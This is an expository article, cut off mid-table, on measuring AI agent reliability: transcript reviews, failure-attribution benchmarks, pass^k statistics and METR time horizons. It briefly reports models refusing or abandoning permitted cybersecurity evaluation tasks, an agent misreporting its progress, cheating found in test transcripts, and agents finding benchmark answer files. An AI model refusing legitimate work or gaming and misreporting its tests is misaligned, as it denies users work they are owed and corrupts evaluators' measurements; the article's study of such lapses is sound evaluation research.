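A transcript is the full record of an agent's run, including its messages, its tool calls and their results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, produces thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how its staff examined 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models, each of which had attempted each of 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. In each task, the agent had to find and submit a hidden piece of text called a flag.

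By the usual measure, the newest models from two developers each solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The testers read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noticed that some models refused the task, while others gave up partway. They then wrote programs to look for these patterns in the rest of the transcripts.

The length of the transcripts revealed that a model labelled B4 had often not really tried. About 30% of its transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in these were some version of a refusal. B4 usually typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its score for at least 30% of its attempts therefore did not measure its skill.

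Three other models tended to stop using their tools and write long messages of resignation. One message, which resembled the farewells from the vending machine simulations, began "My dearest friend" and described an insurmountable obstacle.

To measure how common this was, the testers had another language model label messages from ten unsolved and ten solved tasks. On the unsolved tasks, three older models wrote in 20 to 60% of their messages that the task was impossible, that they needed more information, or that the user should do something. The two newest models almost never wrote such messages.

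UK AISI did not check these labels against human judgement, and the labelling model saw only one message at a time. It flagged almost nothing in the messages from B5, one of the two newest models, but a simple keyword search found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. The labelling model covered only some of the tasks, so the two results may be compatible, but someone who relied on it alone would have missed the problem.

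Reading transcripts can also show how agents with the same score differ. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives the example of two agents with similar pass rates, one of which is more likely to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, has used AI tools to find cheating in the transcripts of its own tests. It has also written a paper with UK AISI and others on how to review transcripts. In October 2026, UK AISI released Transect, a free program that helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

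### Naming the step that went wrong

A search for farewells would find the end of Sonnet's business but not the earlier misreading of a delivery date. Researchers call the search for the original mistake "failure attribution". In a typical test, a language model reads the transcript of a failed run and must identify the decisive error, usually defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

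Who&When, a widely used benchmark for finding the step that caused a failure, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. *AgenTracer*, which introduced a small model trained to find that step, reported that the best reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised the accuracy on Who&When to 52.7% with the model GLM-5.2. When GLM-5.2 was just given the whole transcript and asked for the step, it was right only 17.9% of the time, but its answer was within three steps of the right one 68.5% of the time.

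Their method first maps which steps used information from earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and assesses whether correcting the step would have led to success. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. An agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and the team gave the wrong total at step 19. The method correctly traced the failure to step 16.

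TRAIL, another benchmark, also uses transcripts with errors marked by people, and sorts the errors into types. Marking errors by hand is slow, so *Who&When Pro* creates them instead. It replays a successful run up to some step, inserts an error there, and lets the run continue to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 1,140 long runs that failed without any interference. The table gives the best result on each benchmark, from Deng and colleagues for the first two and from Zhang and colleagues for the third.

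| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Average steps per run | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | Inserted | 7.5 (whole benchmark) | 80.3% |
| Who&When | Natural | 22.2 | 52.7% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156.3 | 24.1% |

The 80.3% probably overstates how well these methods would work on real failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can give away the answer. It also examined a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors, where a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors but worse on the natural ones.

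The runs in LongRCA Bench are closer in length to a year of running a vending machine. Half of them continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a different error in the budget but not this one. The 24.1% came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model, using a method that Zhang and colleagues designed for long transcripts. On a smaller set of 200 runs, the same method found the exact step 30% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. Length may not be the only reason for the low scores, because the benchmarks also contain different kinds of tasks.

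People find the task difficult too. Two of the computer science students who labelled LongRCA Bench chose the same step only 40.3% of the time when they examined the same run, and 38.1% of their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. An accuracy of 30% is better than it looks, because some of the "wrong" steps may be ones a careful person would also choose.

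The failure of Sonnet's vending machine run can reasonably be blamed on more than one error. By the usual definition, the decisive error was probably the misread delivery date. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and still recovered, more than 800 messages later, so a developer could just as well blame Sonnet's later failure to check the storage again. Preventing the misread date would remove one cause of such runs, while teaching the agent to check again might also help it recover from mistakes nobody has seen yet.

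Even imperfect attribution can help developers improve agents. Deng and colleagues added their method's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. The agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone.

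## Customer-service agents given the same task several times

Reading transcripts takes time, and the reader has to know what to look for. It is easier to find lapses by giving an agent the same task several times and counting its successes. Customer service suits this approach because the tasks are short and a program can check the results. Consistency also matters in this work, because two customers who make the same request under the same rules should get the same answer.

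*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, gives an agent the same task several times. In each task, a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent has to handle the customer's request while following a written policy. The agent can ask questions and use tools to read and change the shop's or airline's database. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state, and the agent passes if they match. The customer's goal stays the same in every attempt, but the conversation can vary because language models write both sides of it.

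### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. With more attempts, pass@k tends to rise and pass^k to fall.

pass@k suits work that someone can check before using it, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests. It is a poor guide to customer service, where eight attempts would mean eight different customers. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of software calls, points out that an agent whose calls have lasting effects doesn't get free retries.

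If an agent has the same chance p of success on every attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times and count c successes. Using c/n in place of p makes pass^k too high on average, because a lucky count raises the k-th power by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it. Yao and colleagues instead consider every way of choosing k of the n runs, and take the share of these choices in which all k runs succeeded:

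pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The matching estimate for pass@k subtracts the share of choices in which all k runs failed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Both estimates are unbiased. Testers calculate them for each task and then average over the tasks. The table shows the results for one task after five runs.

| Successes in five runs | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^3 using c/n for p |
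|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% | 22% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% | 6% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of formula can noticeably change a published result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. It reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, so the unbiased formula gives 8.7%. The published figure raises each task's observed success rate, c/n, to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes counts as 36% instead of zero.

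### GPT-4o's retail results in 2024

OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the strongest models when τ-bench appeared. It solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but *τ-bench* reports a pass^8 of just under 25% on the same tasks. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4o, but the two figures still illustrate how to read such results.

If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task and the attempts were independent, it would succeed eight times in a row on about 2% of the tasks (0.61^8). The measured rate was more than ten times as high, so some tasks must have been much easier than others. If GPT-4o had instead solved 61% of the tasks every time and the rest never, its pass^8 would have been 61%. The measured rate was lower, which means that many tasks had an uncertain outcome.

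An agent would fit these results if it always solved a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance of solving each of the others. Its average would be 25% + 75% × 0.48, or 61%. The uncertain tasks would add almost nothing to pass^8, since 0.48^8 is about 0.3%. Other mixtures fit too, including some with tasks the agent never solves.

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, writes that pass^k would equal the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k if runs were independent, and attributes the usual gap to dependence between runs. That could be right for a single task. Over a whole benchmark, though, the gap appears even when every run is independent, because the tasks an agent solves reliably account for nearly all the cases in which all k runs succeed.

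### Differences between tasks and variation within them

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of variation. Suppose the agent's chance of success on task i is pᵢ, and the average over all tasks is μ. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is then

μ(1 − μ) = variance of pᵢ between tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

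The last term is the variation within tasks. It is zero only if, on each task, the agent either always succeeds or always fails. In the GPT-4o mixture above, the total is 0.238, with 0.051 between tasks and 0.187 within them. The left side depends only on the average success rate, so running each task once gives the total but not how it splits between the two terms.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 87 tasks with Anthropic's Sonnet and found a score variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. Nearly a quarter of the variation in recorded scores thus depended on which run the testers saved. Scores on most tasks hardly changed, and a minority of tasks accounted for the variation between runs. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. The average score barely moved when the testers repeated the tasks, because gains on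 some tasks cancelled losses on others.

The two kinds of variation also affect how precise a benchmark score is. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average as

(variance between tasks) / M + (average variance within tasks) / (M × N).

More runs reduce only the second term. In the paper's simulated example, 20 tasks with 20 runs each gave an average of 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far too low for estimating how the agent would do on other tasks. More runs are enough to estimate how it does on these 20 tasks alone.

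Milletarì and Kundu also used the Thinkingbox tasks to compare Qwen-3.8-27B before and after extra reinforcement learning. Its average success rate in the banking scenario rose from 48% to 62%. Over the whole benchmark, the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, but its estimated pass^k rose, so the training had mostly made it more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The success rate rose on 69 of the 104 banking tasks but fell on 28, which the higher average doesn't show. Some of these changes were small enough to be chance.

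### Princeton's reliability scores

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran their 15 models five times per task on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Where they could, they set to zero the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The remaining variation came from sources such as small rounding differences on busy servers.

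To measure how often an agent's results agree, they take the share p of successful runs on each task and calculate

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

The 0.25 is the largest variance a pass-or-fail result can have. Five identical results score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The overall score is the average over the tasks. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average about 0.2 rather than 0, because some tasks would by chance get four or five results the same.

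An earlier version of the formula contained a mistake, which four readers independently pointed out. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the latest results, explains the correction. The old formula divided the variance by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at that success rate, but it estimated the variance with a method that enlarges it to allow for small samples. With five runs, the result was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. The program subtracted this from one and replaced the negative score with zero. A task with four successes out of five therefore scored zero, the same as a task with three, and the measure amounted to the share of tasks with five identical results.

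Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. All the agents were more accurate on these, but their consistency did not reliably improve, probably because a wrong answer key tends to make an agent fail every time, and the formula treats five failures as perfect agreement. On GAIA, agents had been able to find the official answers, for example in a file in their working folder or in online copies of the benchmark. The Princeton researchers blocked this access and repeated the tests.

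*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, uses later versions of the airline and retail tasks that include several corrections. Errors in the original benchmark may therefore have caused some of GPT-4o's failures in 2024.

Counting consistent failure as consistency greatly affects the rankings. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. An agent that solves 50.3% has the lowest consistency, 0.55. *SEATauBench* avoids this by dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate. Tasks that an agent never solves add nothing to either number, so the ratio measures how much of the agent's success is repeatable.

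Princeton's overall reliability score rose much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But this score is only weak evidence about lapses. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score, or a ninth of the total. The rest of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, so an agent loses points for reaching the right result by a new route. Scores for coping with tool errors and changed data formats had little room to rise because they were already close to their maximum. The six most reliable agents on the tracker are also the six most accurate.

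The predictability results may matter more to a company that wants to use these agents. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On τ-bench, most models were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so a company could not make such an agent safe by passing its least confident cases to a person. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly able to pick out their own failures.

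### Whether more capable models become reliable

Rabanser and colleagues accept that enough capability must eventually bring reliability, since an agent that never fails is perfectly reliable. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. An agent's average success rate must be close to perfect to guarantee reliability. If attempts are independent and this average is a, pass^8 can be as low as a^8, when all the tasks are equally hard for the agent, or as high as a, when it solves each task either every time or never.

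| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2% | 61% |
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

An average success rate of 80% or 90% is a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed eight times in a row. Two agents that both average 99% can differ only slightly on that measure.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that better models are more consistent. Agents had to use logs and performance measurements from a large online service to find the component that caused a fault. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted each of 90 cases three times. Each model worked in two harnesses, one that let it query the data and another built on the coding agent Codex.

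Luna's results were inconsistent on 32 to 36% of the cases, depending on the harness: it solved them in some runs and failed them in others. Sol was inconsistent on only 7 to 8%. The share of cases solved at least once was 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol than for Luna, so most of Sol's higher accuracy came from solving every time the cases that Luna solved only sometimes. With Codex, Luna's accuracy was 62% in one run and 76% in another, while Sol's stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%. Giving the models more time to reason raised their accuracy by only a few points.

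*APIFlow-Bench* found a similar pattern when it ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. When a task counted as solved only if all five attempts succeeded, the leading models scored just 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower than on a single attempt, while GPT-5 mini scored 14.6 points lower and GPT-5.4 mini 26.3. The weakest model solved 85% of the tasks at least once, and the best solved 92%. If capability means being able to solve a task at all, these models were almost equally capable, and their ranking mostly reflected consistency. Defining capability as the average score on one attempt would already include consistency, so it would hardly be surprising that more capable models are more consistent.

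Other results from 2026 show that a strong model can still be erratic. *One Success Isn't Reliability* covers Thinkingbox, and *E-Bench* tests agents that make changes in real software products.

| Benchmark | Model | Attempts per task | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E-Bench* | Kimi K3 | 3 | 87.6% | 58.8% |
| *E-Bench* | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 83.0% | 57.6% |
| Thinkingbox | Kimi K3 | 20 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
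| Thinkingbox | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| Thinkingbox | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 89.4% | 10.9% |

On Thinkingbox, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, but second over 20 attempts, with 46.9%. At least three models therefore had higher average scores but were less dependable. Claude Opus 5 ranked first over 20 attempts, with 47.5%. It also had the highest pass^3 in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), at 78.8%, though that test had only 17 tasks.

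Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their attempts can vary more. A simpler explanation may account for much of the pattern. When a weak model improves, many tasks go from never solved to sometimes solved, which lowers its consistency. Consistency rises once the model is good enough that further improvement moves tasks from sometimes solved to always solved.

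The tracker's figures fit this explanation. Outcome consistency is 0.80 for the agent that solves 17% of its tasks, between 0.55 and 0.73 for those that solve 44 to 53%, and between 0.81 and 0.87 for those that solve 75 to 80%. Luna could already solve about 85% of the root-cause cases at least once, which left a stronger model few new cases to solve but many to solve more consistently. If this explanation is right, the Princeton researchers and Bi and colleagues were mostly observing different stages of the same progress.

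This can't be the whole explanation, because models with similar abilities still differ a lot on Thinkingbox. The evidence on both sides is also limited. Bi and colleagues compared two models from one developer, and three runs will miss some of the variation. Princeton's clean τ-bench set has only 26 tasks. If an agent solves 80% of them, the standard error of its estimated success rate on similar tasks would be between 3.5 and 8 percentage points, depending on how much of the variation is between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. Differences in consistency between two models could easily be due to chance.

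### Why computer-use agents vary from run to run

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of this variation in agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. On the OSWorld benchmark, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten.

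To test whether randomness in how the model chooses its words caused the inconsistency, the researchers removed it for three smaller models. They set the temperature to zero and made the calculations independent of whatever else the server was processing. This raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. Since the models themselves no longer behaved randomly, small differences on the screen or in the computer's timing must have led them to act differently.

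With larger models, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried several other changes. The table shows pass^3 for each.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries after hearing only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
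| Retries after hearing what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Vague instructions were a major cause. An instruction may have several reasonable readings, but the grading program accepts only one, so an agent that reads it differently each time will sometimes fail without making a mistake a person would recognize. Clearer instructions helped all three models, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote them by consulting the grading program, which real users don't have. The explanations given during retries also drew on the grading results.

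Clearer instructions also raised average scores, which alone would raise pass^3. *SEATauBench* divides pass^3 by the single-attempt rate, which better shows the effect on consistency. With clearer instructions, this ratio rose from 0.79 to 0.85 for GPT-5 and from 0.87 to 0.92 for Claude, but fell from 0.70 to 0.69 for Kimi, even though Kimi solved more tasks.

Agents also varied because they chose a different plan each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model compare successful and failed runs of a task and write a plan for later attempts. After two rounds of this, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude's fell slightly. The researchers suspect that Claude, which tends to solve tasks with code, made changes that didn't show on the screen, so the comparison of its runs missed them.

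Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, also found that the details agents gave their tools, such as search terms and dates, varied most when the request was vague. Six older models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times. They usually called the same tools in the same order. The details varied more, but this was mostly harmless. Agents succeeded 90% of the time where the order of the tools was steady from run to run, compared with 61% where it was not. Hard tasks could cause both unsteady behaviour and failure, so making an agent follow a fixed order would not necessarily help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues got mixed results when they made their smaller models reuse a plan written before the first attempt.

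### Triggers that identical repeats miss

Repeating one task can't reveal a lapse whose trigger isn't in the task. Real customers, for example, word the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. Most of the leading models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, where an agent has few sensible actions to choose from, but several handled it much worse on GAIA.

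*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that added hazards to the agent's surroundings. The five models that did best on the ordinary tasks solved 92.9% of them, but only 46.3% of the hazardous versions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the ordinary tasks on a single attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous versions in at least one of four attempts. All 13 models that ran four times lost more tasks by failing every attempt than by failing only some.

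These failures look more like triggered lapses or missing skills than bad luck, and a high pass^k on the ordinary tasks did not reveal them. The models also ranked differently on the hazardous tasks, where GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth to first and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from a tie for third to eighth.

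## How small error rates add up over long software tasks

Customer-service conversations are short, but companies also give agents programming jobs that would take a person hours or days. On a longer task, an agent has more chances to make a mistake that it never corrects.

### Task length in human working time

The most widely used measure of the length of task an agent can finish comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them, records how long they take, and has each model attempt each task several times. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts 80% success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons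 of Frontier AI Models* explains, these figures measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve that it fits to each model's results. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P(t) to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

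Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The interval is so wide because METR has few long tasks, even after it raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). When METR added the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

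The newest figures come from AI companies' own work, and they are much lower. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' data with an estimate of METR's 80% horizon for the best models in September, extrapolated from other benchmarks. That estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam concludes that the benchmark greatly overstates what agents can do in real work. METR also describes its tasks as much cleaner than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can score them.

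### What a constant hazard rate implies

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but does not explain why. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumes that a long task consists of many small parts, that failing any one of them ruins the whole, and that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. The chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. Here it is a constant, λ. Ord's explanation fits an early impression reported in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

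Divide a task of length t into n short intervals. The chance of failing in each is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). The chance of success is one half at the 50% horizon, T50, which gives λ = ln 2 / T50 and

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with T50 as the half-life. The length of task that the agent completes with probability p is then

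T(p) = T50 × log₂(1/p).

The table applies this to a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The last column instead uses METR's type of curve, with an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours, close to Opus 4.6's.

| Success rate | Share of 50% horizon, constant hazard | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
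| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.8 hours | 19 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 10 minutes | 21 seconds |

Someone who can accept one failure in a hundred could give this agent ten-minute tasks under one assumption but almost no tasks under the other. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace. The horizons would also grow at the same pace under a constant hazard rate, since doubling T50 would double all the others.

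### Where the measured curves differ

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, rather than a third. Part of this gap comes from the way METR fits the curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises these failures heavily, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record. The ratio between them rose from about a tenth to nearly a quarter.

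Mistakes in the estimated human times probably distort the ratio in the same direction, raising the best models' 50% horizon and lowering their 80% horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though it hardly affected how fast the horizons double.

METR also tried a success curve capped at 99.5%, to allow for failures unrelated to task length. It based the cap loosely on research in which people failed trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. If such a cap exists, an agent has no 99.9% horizon, because it fails even the shortest tasks at least 0.5% of the time.

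Differences between tasks of the same length matter more. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It attempted each task six times, and of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have solved only about 1.6% of the tasks all six times. Much of the 50% therefore reflects which tasks GPT-5 could do rather than how often it made mistakes.

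A mixture of easy and hard tasks can flatten the curve even if the hazard rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 100 hours. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, a ratio of roughly one to seven. The hazard rate appears to fall as tasks get longer only because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. METR's pass-or-fail results don't include when in a run the agent went wrong, so they can't be used to tell whether the curve is flat for this reason or because the agent really becomes more dependable as it goes on.

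Difficulty doesn't rise steadily with length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If the hazard rate were constant, a 30-minute task would be almost ten times as likely to fail as a 3-minute one. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, some models even did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours.

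OpenAI's internal figures fit a constant hazard rate worst of all. At a constant rate, 80% success at 12 minutes would imply about 11% at two hours (0.8^10) and 1% at four hours (0.8^20), but the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The kind of work probably explains much of the gap. Agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but succeeded at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks would sharply lower the 80% horizon even if the agents had no lapses.

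### Errors that lead to more errors

Human working time is only a rough guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, counted the agent's steps directly. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

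n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,930 at 99.99%. The two improvements would look tiny on a benchmark of single steps, but each lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant. To measure only how well models carry out a plan, they gave each model the plan and all the necessary facts. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, it got one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Nearly all the models were perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, one of the best, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single step.

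The models also made more mistakes per step as the task went on. The growing length of the text might have caused this, or their earlier mistakes might have led to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy on a later turn. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, so length alone had some effect. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model continues the text it is given, and another mistake is a more likely continuation when that text is full of mistakes.

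Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason in writing before they answer largely avoided it. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000, and Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 432. Adding numbers is much simpler than running a business, but the result helps explain why one malformed tool request could lead to 1,300 messages of failure in the vending machine simulation.

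### How repairs change the calculation

Self-conditioning means that the hazard rate depends on what happened earlier in the run. It has no effect on the success rate if the first mistake always ruins the task, because nothing after that mistake can change the result. It matters when an agent can recover from mistakes, which is often possible on software tasks. For example, when a program crashes or fails a test, the agent can read the error message and fix the code.

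Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If it fixes none of them, it completes a 69-step task half the time. If it notices and fixes 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps cause a lasting failure, and it completes a 346-step task half the time. In general, fixing a share r of mistakes multiplies the length of task it can complete half the time by about 1/(1 − r), so going from 80% to 90% doubles that length. Better error-checking can therefore extend an agent's tasks as much as making fewer mistakes.

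Suppose self-conditioning raises the agent's error rate from 1% to 5% after its first mistake, because the mistake stays in its text even after the agent fixes it. If the agent still fixes 80% of its mistakes, its chance of a lasting failure rises from 0.2% to 1% per step, and the length it can complete half the time drops from 346 steps to about 147. The hazard rate then rises during a run, whereas a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes it fall. The two effects could partly cancel, so a curve that looks like a constant hazard rate wouldn't prove that the hazard is constant.

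Ord noticed that people's success on METR's tasks fell more slowly than exponentially as the tasks got longer, and suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. The slower decline could also come from differences between tasks or between the people who attempted them.

### Ten models on tasks of four lengths

METR's time horizons don't distinguish between tasks an agent always fails and tasks it sometimes fails. Repeated runs at several task lengths can separate the two when scored with pass^k and similar measures. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of human working time. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. The table shows average single-attempt success rates in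 the simpler harness.

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
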